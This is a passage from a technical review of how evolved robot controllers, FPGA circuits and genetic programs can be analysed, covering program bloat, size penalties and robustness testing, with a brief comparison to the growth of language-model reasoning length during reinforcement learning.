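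Thompson and colleagues then drew the complete state diagram of one successful controller. The controller has four states, one for each on-off combination of the two motors. Some changes of state waited for the 9 Hz clock, while others happened at once. They could convince themselves that this simple-looking diagram was consistent with what the robot did, but they thought it would have been very difficult to predict the behaviour from the diagram. The robot's movement determines the next echoes, and chance also matters because the next state can depend on whether an echo pulse is present when the clock ticks.

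Freedom over timing helped the search. When the experimenters forced every signal to wait for the clock, as in the design that engineers find easiest to analyse, all three runs failed. When no signal waited, three runs each produced a recognisable wall-avoider, though a much worse one than the search found with freedom over timing. Three runs are few, but the result fits the view that the usual restrictions rule out useful designs.

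The controller also tolerated damage. Thompson and colleagues reversed each of the 32 bits in turn, ran the robot sixteen times with each fault, and found that it still performed quite well. They had expected this, because a mutation changes a bit in the same way as a fault, but they couldn't tell how much of the tolerance came from evolution and how much from the look-up table design.

### Networks that change continuously

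Many simulated agents have a continuous-time recurrent neural network as their controller. Each of its neurons obeys the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here y_i is the activation of neuron i, which varies smoothly over time. The sum is the input from the other neurons. The function σ turns the activation of neuron j into an output between 0 and 1, the bias θ_j shifts the activation level at which that output rises, and the weight w_ji determines how strongly neuron j excites or inhibits neuron i. I_i is sensor input, if there is any. The term −y_i makes the activation fade when there is no input, and a neuron with a large time constant τ_i reacts slowly. "Recurrent" means that connections can form loops. A neuron's activity can therefore depend on earlier events, which gives the network a memory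 without a separate store.

An evolutionary search sets the weights, biases and time constants. A typical example comes from Garvie, Flascher and colleagues (2020), in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, who evolved such a network to steer a small wheeled robot around obstacles. Six neurons received the readings of six infrared sensors, three neurons in the middle had connections to themselves and each other, and two drove the wheels. The genotype was a list of 55 numbers: 33 weights, 11 biases and 11 time constants. Mutation nudged a number up or down by a small random amount. The score added up, over all the time steps of a trial,

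$$V\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\bigr)(1-i)$$

where V is the combined speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between them, and i the strongest infrared reading, which is highest next to an obstacle. Fast, straight driving away from obstacles therefore earned the most. All ten runs succeeded, after about 1,800 generations on average. As with Thompson's tones, the score covers only what the robot does, and the network can distribute the work over its neurons in any way that drives the wheels well.

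### The agent that catches circles

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, evolves networks of this type to study how simple behaviour that seems to need thought can arise. His best-known agent, which he analysed in a 2003 paper, moves left and right along the floor of a simulated two-dimensional space while a circle or a diamond falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

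The agent has 14 neurons. Seven receive input from distance sensors, five interneurons connect to each other in loops, and two motor neurons move the body. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out the full model as 16 equations: one for each neuron, one for the agent's horizontal position relative to the object, and one for the object's height. The equation for the horizontal position is

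$$\dot{x} = 5\,\bigl[\sigma(y_{13}+\theta_{13}) - \sigma(y_{14}+\theta_{14})\bigr]$$

so the difference between the two motor neurons' outputs gives the velocity. The object simply falls at a speed of 3.

The evolved agent unexpectedly passes back and forth beneath an object several times before settling under it or moving away. Nobody could predict this scanning by reading the equations, even though they are complete. Beer set out to explain this behavior.

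He divided the system into two parts, the network together with the body and the environment, rather than into groups of neurons. For the first part, he worked out which way the agent would eventually move if the object stayed at a given position relative to it. Repeating this for every position gives a map of where the agent would end up moving towards the object and where it would end up moving away. For the second part, he traced the agent's actual paths during trials and laid them over the map.

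The paths show that scanning is a series of overshoots and reversals. An agent moving towards an object may enter a region where the velocity on the map points away from the object. The agent reverses if it stays there long enough for its own velocity to approach the value on the map, and overshoots if it crosses the region too quickly. The maps for circles and diamonds differ so that the series ends under a circle but off to the side of a diamond.

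Beer then drew a separate map for each of four interneurons, showing how much it contributed to the agent's velocity at every position. For circles, the four maps add up to roughly the whole network's map. The fifth interneuron appeared to play no significant role. The analysis identifies what each neuron contributes, but that contribution is a pattern of pushes to the left and right that varies with position, with no label such as "circle detector". Beer concluded that the network alone does not "know" circles from diamonds, and that the distinction arises only over time, as network, body and falling object interact.

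Philosophers have disagreed about what sort of explanation this is. Many had assumed that the mathematics of dynamical systems yields general laws of behaviour but does not describe mechanisms. Zednik argues that Beer did describe a mechanism, with parts, operations and an organisation, and that its parts are the embodied network and its surroundings. If he is right, people who look for the parts of an evolved controller only among its neurons may not find them.

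### Changing one thing at a time

In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Paul Fitzpatrick, then a student at MIT, repeated an earlier version of Beer's task and experimented on the resulting agent. The networks had the same arrangement of seven, five and two neurons, and evolved in a population of 100 over several thousand generations. Such networks are hard to analyse rigorously once they have more than two neurons, so Fitzpatrick studied the agent's behaviour first and used the results to narrow down what to look for inside the network.

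The first experiments showed that the agent told circles from diamonds by their width. The circles had a diameter of 30 units and the diamonds had sides of 30, so a diamond seen from below was 30√2, or about 42, units wide. When Fitzpatrick presented a circle 42 units wide, the agent avoided it, and it caught a diamond that was only 30 units wide. Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for the task measured width in some way. This was an easier way to score well than telling smooth objects from pointed ones, which Beer, the task's designer, had speculated such an agent might do.

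Fitzpatrick then let one sensor at a time respond as if the object had the opposite shape. Only two of the seven mattered. These two sensors' active periods overlapped for a diamond and were separated by a gap for a circle. By artificially varying the length of the gap, Fitzpatrick could produce any response from full approach to full flight.

Simply observing the network revealed little, because the activation of every interneuron correlated with the width of the object. This is unsurprising, because each sensor feeds every interneuron and each interneuron feeds all the others. Fitzpatrick learned more by interfering with the network. Suddenly changing the activation of three of the interneurons had little effect at any time. Doing the same to either of the other two could reverse the outcome, but only during a limited period of the fall, which matched the period in which swapping the object's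 shape still changed the response.

Fitzpatrick found the cue, the two sensors that pick it up, the two neurons that matter most, and when they matter. The route from the sensors to those neurons remained unclear. It was extremely hard to trace the cause of a small early difference in one of the neurons, and Fitzpatrick got no further than the correlation with width.

### Modules and lesions

A designer who wants to know what each part of a controller does may build the parts in from the start. The evolutionary robotics researcher Stefano Nolfi tried this in 1997 with a robot that had to clear an arena by picking up objects and dropping them outside. An observer would naturally split the task into finding an object, gripping it, carrying it to the wall and releasing it. Nolfi compared five network designs. In one, he assigned one module to control the robot when its gripper was empty and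 another when it was full. In another, each output had two competing modules, and evolution determined which one was in control at any moment.

The design that left the allocation to evolution performed best, but its modules did not correspond to finding, gripping, carrying or releasing. Nolfi argued that an observer describes the task as a series of achievements, whereas the network has to deal with sensor readings and motor commands, and situations that the observer groups under one achievement may call for quite different responses. Nolfi supplied the modules himself, so the experiment can't show whether evolution would form any unprompted. It does show that even when a network has clear boundaries between its parts, working out what the parts are for may still take a lot of work.

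Neuroscientists often study what a brain area does by observing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Ranit Aharonov, Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and their colleagues applied this method to evolved networks in the early 2000s, partly to improve the method. Damaging one neuron at a time can mislead, because if either of two neurons can do a job alone, losing either one changes nothing, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that both are useless.

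Their remedy was to damage neurons in many combinations. In one version they borrowed the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint profit fairly among partners. Let N be the set of all n neurons and v(S) the agent's score when only the neurons in S are intact. The contribution of neuron i is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

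which is the average difference that neuron i makes when the neurons are added one by one in random order. In the example of the two interchangeable neurons, each gets half of the credit. The contributions of all the neurons add up to the difference between the score of the intact network and that of a network with no working neurons.

The same group's work also suggests that evolution does not always spread a function over the whole network. In some of their agents, which searched a simulated arena for food, a single "command neuron" switched the network between exploring and feeding. A designer might have built that part in much the same way. The lesion method is limited, however, because a contribution value measures how much a neuron matters to the score but doesn't show what the neuron does.

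### Robots run by transistors

The Sussex group returned to hardware in 2020 with a harder problem than Thompson's wall avoidance. Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits on a chip of 256 programmable transistors, using a 6,144-bit genotype. The circuits controlled a robot with six infrared sensors and a poor panoramic camera whose images arrived 0.6 seconds late. The researchers also evolved five visual filters, each of which reduced part of the image to a single voltage.

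They set three tasks in order, and each search began with circuits from the previous one.

| Task | Generations needed (average of ten runs) | Score of one real robot, as share of its simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 261 | 95.1% |
| Also find a red and black target in an empty arena | a further 1,228 | 96.3% |
| Also find it among coloured cylinders that often hide it | a further 5,590 | 93.1% |

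Every run succeeded at every stage. Garvie and colleagues had to use a circuit simulator to see how the circuits worked, because they couldn't measure the voltages inside the chip. A program removed cells at random, much as Thompson's had clamped them, and restored a cell if the motor outputs changed too much. It then tried fixing the remaining transistors on or off. A transistor fixed on behaves roughly like a resistor, and one fixed off roughly like a gap, so what was left could be simplified using the rules for combining resistors.

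One obstacle avoider kept 167 cells after the first stage and shrank to a network of ten resistors after the last. The network steers as an engineer would expect, with an obstacle on the left slowing the right wheel so that the robot turns right. When the experimenters fixed the transistors on the real chip in the same way, the robot still avoided obstacles, but it moved more slowly, sometimes circled the arena in the less efficient direction, and scored significantly lower.

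The method worked less well on the circuit that found the target among the cylinders. Four of its transistors could not easily be fixed on or off. With the rest fixed, the robot reached the target from everywhere except one quarter of the arena, and the version made only of resistors did so only from the easiest starting positions. Garvie and colleagues take the drop in performance as indirect evidence that the full circuits rely on changes over time that the simplification removed. They also mention more ordinary possible causes, including errors in the simulator and a test that mostly varied the sensor inputs one at a time.

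Watching the robot explained part of what the simplified circuit did not capture. With its visual inputs switched off, the robot drives in a circle 12 cm in radius. One filter responds to brightness at the front right, and when three white cylinders come into view there, the robot straightens its path. Because of where the cylinders stand, this brings it to the target, where a different filter and the infrared sensors keep it. This account is probably incomplete, since the robot also found the target after the experimenters moved it.

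When Garvie and colleagues bypassed the chip's transistors, so that it could only route signals, no run produced a controller that could even avoid obstacles. Arrays of simple threshold switches, which have no inner dynamics, also failed. Arrays of units that respond gradually succeeded in five runs out of ten. The ten-resistor version also avoided obstacles, so the task does not require a complicated circuit with inner dynamics. The richer material may have made a good design easier for the search to reach.

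### Explanations without separate parts, and their reach

A controller can be understood even when no part of it has a separate job. Beer explained how his agent scans without finding a neuron for circles or a neuron for diamonds. An oscillator that Thompson and colleagues evolved in simulation is a simpler example. It consisted of 68 connected logic gates, each with a delay of a few billionths of a second, yet it produced only about 4,000 pulses a second. They ran a program that searched for groups of gates forming a module, and it found none. They still identified the principle by looking at signals inside the network. Trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step, which produces a much slower rhythm. This happens throughout the network, so the explanation applies to the whole and not to any one gate.

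Without separate parts, it is harder to predict the effect of a change. An engineer can replace the timer in a conventional controller and know what else will be affected. When Thompson and colleagues gave the gates in their oscillator new random delays, it stopped working altogether, and knowing the principle it worked on would not have shown anyone how to repair it.

Several newer methods look for structure without assuming that each neuron has its own function. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) describes an agent evolved for a visual categorisation task and analysed with transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past activity helps predict another's activity. *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* proposes a measure of how much an agent's internal states represent its surroundings, and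 argues that such representations emerge as robots evolve to cope with a changing, noisy world. This appears to conflict with the conclusion Beer drew from his circle-catcher, though the agents and tasks differ. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as ways to learn different things about the same system.

All of these successes involve small systems, usually because researchers wanted them small. Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues evolved minimal networks in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop* and say that the small size made thorough investigation easier. Beer could draw his maps on paper because two numbers, the horizontal distance and the height, describe everything that changes in the agent's surroundings, but a robot with a camera has no such map. Lesion studies also get harder as systems grow.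 Fourteen neurons can be intact or damaged in 16,384 combinations, but 256 transistors have about 10⁷⁷, so researchers have to rely on samples.

The philosopher Andy Clark admired Beer's analysis but doubted that it would extend to more capable agents. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, he points out that a child playing the same game could move the wrong way and know at once that it was a mistake. Beer's agent has no judgement apart from its movement, so an analysis that treats neurons, body and environment alike leaves nothing out. Clark expected researchers to find inner states that stand for the shapes in an agent that really knew circles from diamonds. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, defend the models as genuine explanations, arguing that the agents can expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations.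 Both positions could be right, since a small model can refute a claim about what is necessary without showing how a larger system works.

The transistor robots are the best test here of how size affects analysis, and the analysis became less accurate as their task became harder. Apart from size, they also differ from Beer's agent because nobody could measure inside the chip. Garvie and colleagues plan to run the simplification on the chip itself. They also plan to reward small circuits during evolution, in the hope that the results will be easier to analyse.

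## Measurements of size and useless code in evolved programs

Researchers in genetic programming have long rewarded small programs. They began doing so out of necessity, because evolved programs tend to grow until they fill the computer's memory. Much of the added code does nothing. Researchers can inspect every part of a program, so they have been able to measure how much of it matters.

### A program with a dead branch

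Suppose a run has produced this program, in which each operation stands above its two inputs:

```
             +
         /       \
       ×           ×
      / \       /     \
     x   y     −       +
              / \    /   \
             x   x  ×     ×
                   / \   / \
                  3   y x   x
```

As a formula, the program is x·y + (x − x)·(3y + x·x). Its tree has 15 nodes, counting every operation, variable and number. Since x − x is always 0, the right half adds nothing, and the program computes x·y, which needs only three nodes.

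The branch 3y + x·x never affects the output, whatever a mutation or crossover puts in its place. Researchers call such code an *intron*, after the stretches of a gene that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein. The branch x − x also contributes nothing, but if a mutation changed one x to y, 3y + x·x would start to affect the output. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) therefore distinguishes introns, which cannot affect the output even if crossover changes them, from *constants*, branches that give the same output on every test. A program can also be longer than necessary without any dead code, for instance if it contains x + x + x instead of 3x.

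*Bloat* means growth over time. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a common definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

### How fast programs grow

Langdon evolved programs to act as a six-input multiplexer, which uses two of its inputs to select which of the other four to pass on. Each program was a tree of the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and its score was the number of the 64 possible input combinations it handled correctly. Each parent was the best of seven trees drawn at random from the population of 500, and crossover alone produced the children.

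In a typical run, all 500 trees had a perfect score by generation 312, but they kept growing until one reached the limit of a million nodes in generation 5,355. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which only 111 affected the output. A tree from 100 generations later had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 were effective, and the effective part looked much the same. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code was still a small cluster around the root.

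Even without its useless code, the evolved tree is more than four times as large as a multiplexer written by hand. It has 111 effective nodes, while a person can write the multiplexer in 25 nodes with the same four operations.

Arithmetic programs grow too. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved trees of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions to approximate the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. A person could write this polynomial as a tree of 19 nodes. The score was the average error, and only the computer's memory, or a cap set to fit it, limited the size of the trees. They fitted the growth between generations 10 and 1,000 with a power law, size ∝ gᵇ, where g is the generation number. If b were 1, the trees would grow at a steady rate, and if b were 2, their size would quadruple whenever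 the number of generations doubled.

| Population | Runs | Generations | Largest tree in each run, in millions of nodes | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 13 to 15 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 202 to 400 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1,000,000 | 50 to 397, apart from one run | 1.3 to 2.1 in the eight runs with a fit |

In the first run with 4,000 trees, the fitted curve reaches about 34,000 nodes by generation 1,000. The large trees were shaped roughly like random trees, so a tree of a million nodes would be about 2,500 levels deep.

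Some of this growth was useful. In nine of the ten runs with the largest population, the best tree came within 0.01 of the target at every point, and typical runs went on finding more than a thousand ever smaller improvements. The most extreme waste occurred in the runs with 48 trees. In one, the best tree in every generation after the nineteenth returned 0.077 whatever the input. The run continued for a million generations, and its trees grew to as many as 64 million nodes.

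*Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) reports programs of more than two billion instructions. The programs kept improving, but their depth limited improvement, because deep expressions disperse information and a change far from the root often has no effect at the root. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) describes programs that are sequences of instructions instead of trees. They grew to four million instructions over 100,000 generations of learning to predict a chaotic time series, and typical runs still had hundreds of improvements late in the run. Almost all the instructions in these programs move information between storage locations without losing any, so counting dead branches would miss much of what makes the programs hard to follow.

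The proportion of useless code depends heavily on the task and the length of the run. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) evolved populations of 100 formulas for 100 generations on five sets of real data, with thirty runs on each. They recorded the output of every branch on all the training examples. Whenever two branches of a tree had the same outputs, their program replaced the larger with the smaller. This made the average formula two to three times shorter, a far smaller reduction than in Langdon's multiplexers. The runs were shorter, and arithmetic also offers fewer ways to stop a branch from affecting the result. An AND gate ignores one input whenever the other is 0, but the result of most arithmetic operations depends at least slightly on each input.

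The average program size in a population can also be a poor guide to the size of the program a user would keep. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, the average size under ordinary genetic programming first fell and then rose exponentially, but the best program ended up very small.

### The size equation

An equation from evolutionary biology, Price's theorem, shows how selection changes the average size. Suppose a population has N programs with sizes s₁ to s_N and fitnesses f₁ to f_N, and that selection is fitness-proportional, so a program with twice the fitness is twice as likely to become a parent. The probability of choosing program i is its share of the total fitness, f_i / (N f̄), where f̄ is the mean fitness. The expected size of a parent is then

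$$\sum_i s_i\,\frac{f_i}{N\bar f} \;=\; \frac{\overline{s f}}{\bar f}$$

where the bar over s f denotes the mean of size times fitness. Subtracting the old mean size s̄ gives the change:

$$\Delta \bar s \;=\; \frac{\overline{s f}-\bar s\,\bar f}{\bar f} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,f)}{\bar f}$$

The covariance is positive if larger programs tend to be fitter and negative if smaller ones do. Ordinary crossover swaps branches between trees, so on average it doesn't change the mean size that results from selection.

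If four programs have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 1, 1, 2 and 2, their mean size is 25 and their mean fitness is 1.5. The products of size and fitness are 10, 20, 60 and 80, with a mean of 42.5, so the covariance is 42.5 − 25 × 1.5 = 5. The mean size therefore rises by 5 / 1.5, or about 3.3, from 25 to 28.3. Size itself did not contribute to fitness here, and the mean rose because the two fitter programs happened to be the larger ones.

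The formula is not exact for the tournaments Langdon and Banzhaf used to choose parents, but the same reasoning applies. Selection increases the average program size only if larger programs are more likely to become parents, and the equation does not explain why they would be.

### Why larger programs do better

The oldest explanation is that useless code protects programs from crossover. Crossover often breaks a program, but a cut in useless code does no harm. If 100 nodes matter, a random cut hits one of them half the time in a tree of 200 nodes and one time in a hundred in a tree of 10,000. Larger programs therefore have more children that still work, even if the parents all have the same score.

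A second explanation is that many more long programs than short ones can do any given job, because there are countless ways to pad a short program with useless code. Once improvements become rare, the search wanders among equally good programs, most of which are long.

The third explanation is crossover bias. Swapping branches does not change the average program size, but it spreads the sizes out and creates many very small programs. These are usually too small to do the task, so selection discards them and the average rises (lecture slides *GP & Bloat*, 2010).

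Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, tested such ideas by evolving programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail, with and without selection. They found that selection causes the growth, which rules out the idea that random changes add code by themselves. This result doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them involve selection. However, the ant programs changed only by mutation, so crossover bias can't be the sole cause of bloat.

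Langdon's multiplexer runs give the most direct evidence for protection. Once nearly every tree has a perfect score, selection can do little except remove broken children. In one typical run, 6,695 children scored worse than their two perfect parents. The crossovers that broke them tended to remove more code than they added, leaving 51 per cent of these children smaller than the parent that supplied the root and 30 per cent larger. But Langdon found a much larger effect in the parents. In 90 per cent of cases, the parent that supplied the root was already smaller than average, as the protection theory predicts.

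Most of this protection against harmful crossovers came from constants rather than introns. In the 500 generations after the trees first all reached a perfect score, 99.6 per cent of crossovers changed only code below a constant, and fewer than one in 200 of the children lost their perfect score. When crossovers changed other code, about two in five children lost it.

The average size of trees in a population can keep growing even when few trees fail. In one of Langdon and Banzhaf's runs with 500 trees, the average size doubled during the last 2,819 generations, although fitness had stopped improving and an average of only 0.38 trees per generation failed to match the best fitness. Removing one smaller-than-average tree from 500 raises the average size by about 1/500 of the difference between that tree's size and the average of the rest. The failed trees would need to have been about a third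 smaller than average to account for the whole doubling.

If nobody fails, selection has nothing to work on and the average size drifts up and down. Langdon therefore proposed a loose limit, at which a population produces about one broken child per generation:

$$\text{tree size} \;\approx\; \text{population size} \times \text{size of the effective code}$$

For populations of 50 trees, this gives about 25,000 nodes. In ten runs of up to 100,000 generations, the average size had a median of 42,507 nodes, which is fairly close. Individual trees temporarily reached millions of nodes.

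Banzhaf and Bakurov offer weaker evidence for protection. They expected frequent crossover to cause the most growth, but formulas grew larger when mutation was frequent and crossover rare. They suggest that mutation did more damage in these tasks, so formulas needed more protection. However, their mutations also inserted new random branches, and the comparison can't show whether the growth came from those insertions or from the damage.

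The evidence for protection is strongest for late growth, when scores no longer improve. Early on, larger programs may also have higher fitness because they can express better solutions, and crossover bias may contribute. Not every search bloats badly. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves that on two simple artificial problems, a search that mutates a single program keeps it within logarithmic factors of the necessary size. In Langdon and Banzhaf's exceptional run with 48 trees, more than 90 per cent of the population settled on the same five-node tree, which crossover kept copying for a million generations.

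### Penalties for size

The simplest remedy is to subtract a charge for size from the score, which researchers call parsimony pressure. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) attributes it to John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming. Selection then uses f − c·s, where c sets the price of a node. The size equation shows what price stops growth. The covariance of size with the new score is

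$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,\,f-cs) \;=\; \operatorname{Cov}(s,f)-c\operatorname{Var}(s)$$

which is zero if c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s). In the example of the four programs, the covariance is 5 and the variance of the sizes is 125, so c is 0.04.

| Size | Fitness | Fitness − 0.04 × size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.4 |

The new scores add up to 2, and the products of size and new score add up to 50, so the expected size of a parent is 50 / 2 = 25 and the average no longer changes. But the small, poor program in the first row now scores higher than the large, good one in the last row, so the penalty stops growth partly by discarding a program that does the job better.

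The covariance and the variance change during a run, so a fixed size penalty controls size only partially. In *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, Poli and McPhee (2008) recalculated the penalty during the run, which let them hold the average size steady or make it grow in some phases and shrink in others.

Controlling program size can reduce performance. Soule and Foster (1998) report that size penalties often made the average result worse, because some populations "failed" and their poor results hid the success of the others. The table above suggests that a population can fail when the penalty is too high. Short programs that do almost nothing can then take over before a better one appears, and they can be hard to get rid of. Even without a penalty, three of Langdon and Banzhaf's smallest populations were stuck for a time on three-node trees that returned a constant.

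A milder rule uses size only to break ties in fitness. It can't favour a worse program over a better one, but it can still block the search. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses an artificial problem where the score improves only after the search has added several pieces, none of which helps alone. The rule tends to remove the first pieces before the last arrives. On another problem in the paper, the search succeeds only with the rule. Adding a crossover that joins two whole programs end to end lets the search solve both problems with the rule in place. Useless code can therefore become part of later improvements, and how much removing it harms the search depends on the problem.

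### Whether short programs are easier to understand

Researchers often treat smaller programs as easier to understand. Banzhaf and Bakurov write that extracting the effective part makes evolved formulas much easier to interpret. They measured size, error and diversity, but didn't ask anyone to explain a formula or predict its output. Removing the half of a formula that does nothing plausibly helps a reader, but a node count doesn't measure how much the reader then understands.

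Their more drastic simplification shows that judging formulas by length can mislead. It also replaced a branch with a smaller one when their outputs were merely similar, which made formulas 10 to 20 times shorter on average. But the best formulas lost accuracy, and with the roughest settings they hardly improved over the whole run. In an example about concrete, all but the mildest approximation reduced the formula to a single node, which was easy to read but of little use for prediction.

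Thompson's tone discriminator was also small but hard to explain. Size penalties remove one obstacle to understanding, but they do not necessarily produce parts or steps that a person would recognise.

### Koza's analogue circuits

Koza and his colleagues used genetic programming to design analogue circuits from standard components. They tested the candidates in a simulator, so the designs could not depend on accidental physical properties of the hardware, as Thompson's had.

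The evolved program's instructions build a circuit from a simple starting arrangement, and that circuit processes the signal. *Developmental Genetic Programming* gives an example in which one instruction replaces a wire with an inductor and another changes an inductor's value to 0.753 microhenries. Other instructions divide a part of the circuit into parallel branches or insert transistors. At the end, an engineer has an ordinary circuit diagram with a value for each component.

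Some results were recognisable. *Genetic Programming is an Automated Invention Machine* has a table of 21 entries for patented inventions that genetic programming matched, including a voltage-current converter from Mitsumi Electric and a tunable filter from Infineon. One of the evolved filters had the ladder of inductors and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917. An engineer who knows ladder filters can explain such a circuit, even though the search did not reward familiar designs.

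The table also includes a cubic function generator, whose output is proportional to the cube of its input. In a 2003 *Scientific American* article, *Evolving Inventions*, Koza, Keane and Streeter reported that the evolved version was more accurate than the patented one, but that they did not understand how it worked. They had a complete diagram of its standard parts, which had been enough to make some other evolved circuits understandable. The evolved version was more complicated than the human design, and at least one of its transistors contributed nothing.

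### The length of language models' reasoning

Language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning continues, for reasons that only partly match those for growth in evolved programs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from hundreds to thousands of tokens per answer while its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Longer answers can help because they have room for more intermediate steps and for checking a result and trying again. The training formula can also add length that does not help. In the method DeepSeek published in 2024, the loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −0.6, every token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.006 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.0006 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025),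 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed this division and another source of bias, and wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. The closest parallel with evolved programs is what Banzhaf and Bakurov call hitchhiking, in which useless code spreads because it is attached to useful code. Policy gradient training similarly reinforces any pointless steps in a correct answer. But protection against crossover, which best explains late growth in Langdon's programs, gives no reason to expect longer chains of thought, because answers do not undergo crossover.

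## Experiments that changed what evolution was rewarded for

Besides penalizing size, experimenters have rewarded circuits for working on several chips and networks for having few and short connections, and some have kept changing the task itself. Comparing runs with and without such a pressure can show its effect more clearly than dissecting a single circuit can. Most of these experimenters wanted designs that were reliable or easy to adapt, so they seldom measured whether anyone could understand the results.

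### One circuit on five chips

Thompson's tone discriminator worked within a range of about ten degrees and did worse on other chips. Thompson set out to make robustness part of the test in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He began with an "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which a useful circuit has to work. According to Gordon and Bentley's *Evolving Hardware*, the envelope covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip.

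Thompson evolved the final population of the original run further on five FPGAs, each kept at the limits of the operating envelope. Whitley and colleagues recall that he called the apparatus the Evolvatron. A candidate that relied on an unusually slow wire in one chip would now fail on the other four. According to Gordon and Bentley, some robustness evolved in four of five cases. They give no scores, and five cases are few, but the comparison is fairly clean because the population had already solved the task under the old conditions.

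Testing on several chips removes designs that depend on the quirks of one chip, but not designs that depend on properties shared by all chips of that type. The unexplained timing of the original circuit seems to depend on such shared properties, so a circuit could pass on all five chips and still use a mechanism that is missing from its logic diagram.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, ran a similar experiment but added a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore, and the resulting circuit used it. The design behaved exactly the same in an ordinary digital simulator as it did in hardware. This made it much easier to analyze than the original tone discriminator, which had never worked in simulation. The new circuit relied only on behavior covered by the standard digital description of its parts, although no rule had confined the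 search to such designs.

The simulation also showed many transient signals, which are brief pulses that appear while gates are settling. Engineers conventionally design circuits to wait until these pulses have passed, but Miller and Hartmann say in *Untidy Evolution* that the robust clocked circuits exploited them. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson hypothesised that evolution can find circuits that obey the digital model but lie outside the region where human designers look. An engineer could replay such a circuit step by step without recognising a design principle in it.

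The experiment introduced an external clock and tested circuits on more than one chip under varying conditions, so it can't show whether the pressure for robustness alone made the circuit easier to analyse. That pressure may have helped, since a clock lets a circuit measure time without relying on the delays of its own wires, and a search that penalises sensitivity to temperature should favour that. Separating the two effects would require supplying the clock while testing on a single chip in steady conditions.

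### Tolerance of what the test contains

Evolved robustness rarely extends far beyond the test conditions. Adrian Stoica and his colleagues, who worked on electronics for spacecraft, found that multipliers, logic gates and other circuits degraded or failed at extreme temperatures. Gordon and Bentley report that the circuits recovered in every case when the researchers evolved them again at those temperatures. But after 200 generations of this, populations of 50 often did worse under ordinary conditions, where they had worked perfectly before.

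Varying the test cases doesn't always help, either. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier from only part of its truth table, the list of correct outputs for every input. The search found no general solution, even with a new random set of cases in each generation. The rows of a multiplier's table carry about equal amounts of information, so success on some rows is weak evidence of success on the rest. Evolved square-root circuits tolerated missing cases better if those cases affected only the least significant digits.

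Stoica's group also devised a test that favored mechanisms engineers have a model of. In each generation, they evaluated some candidates on a chip and others in a simulator, so a design that relied on physics missing from the simulator was at a disadvantage. They pointed out that one could instead reward circuits for behaving differently in simulation and on the chip, which would encourage the search to use effects the simulator leaves out.

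In a later experiment, the group evolved logic gates from individual transistors. They tested the gates at different signal frequencies and loads, and in simulations with different voltages, temperatures and manufacturing processes. Some of the final gates failed in part of this range. All the gates that had been through the full set of tests worked when they were made as permanent chips.

The test can also include faults. Thompson's *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* proposed this as an alternative to spare parts, using his wall-avoiding robot controller. Testing every candidate with every possible fault would have taken too long, so he aimed to test only the most damaging one. To find it, he averaged the memory bits of the whole population into a single "consensus" controller. Gordon and Bentley report that the first good controllers already had some fault tolerance, which then declined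 because the search concentrated on whichever fault was currently the worst. Eventually, they report, the search found controllers that could tolerate any single fault.

### Noise in simulations

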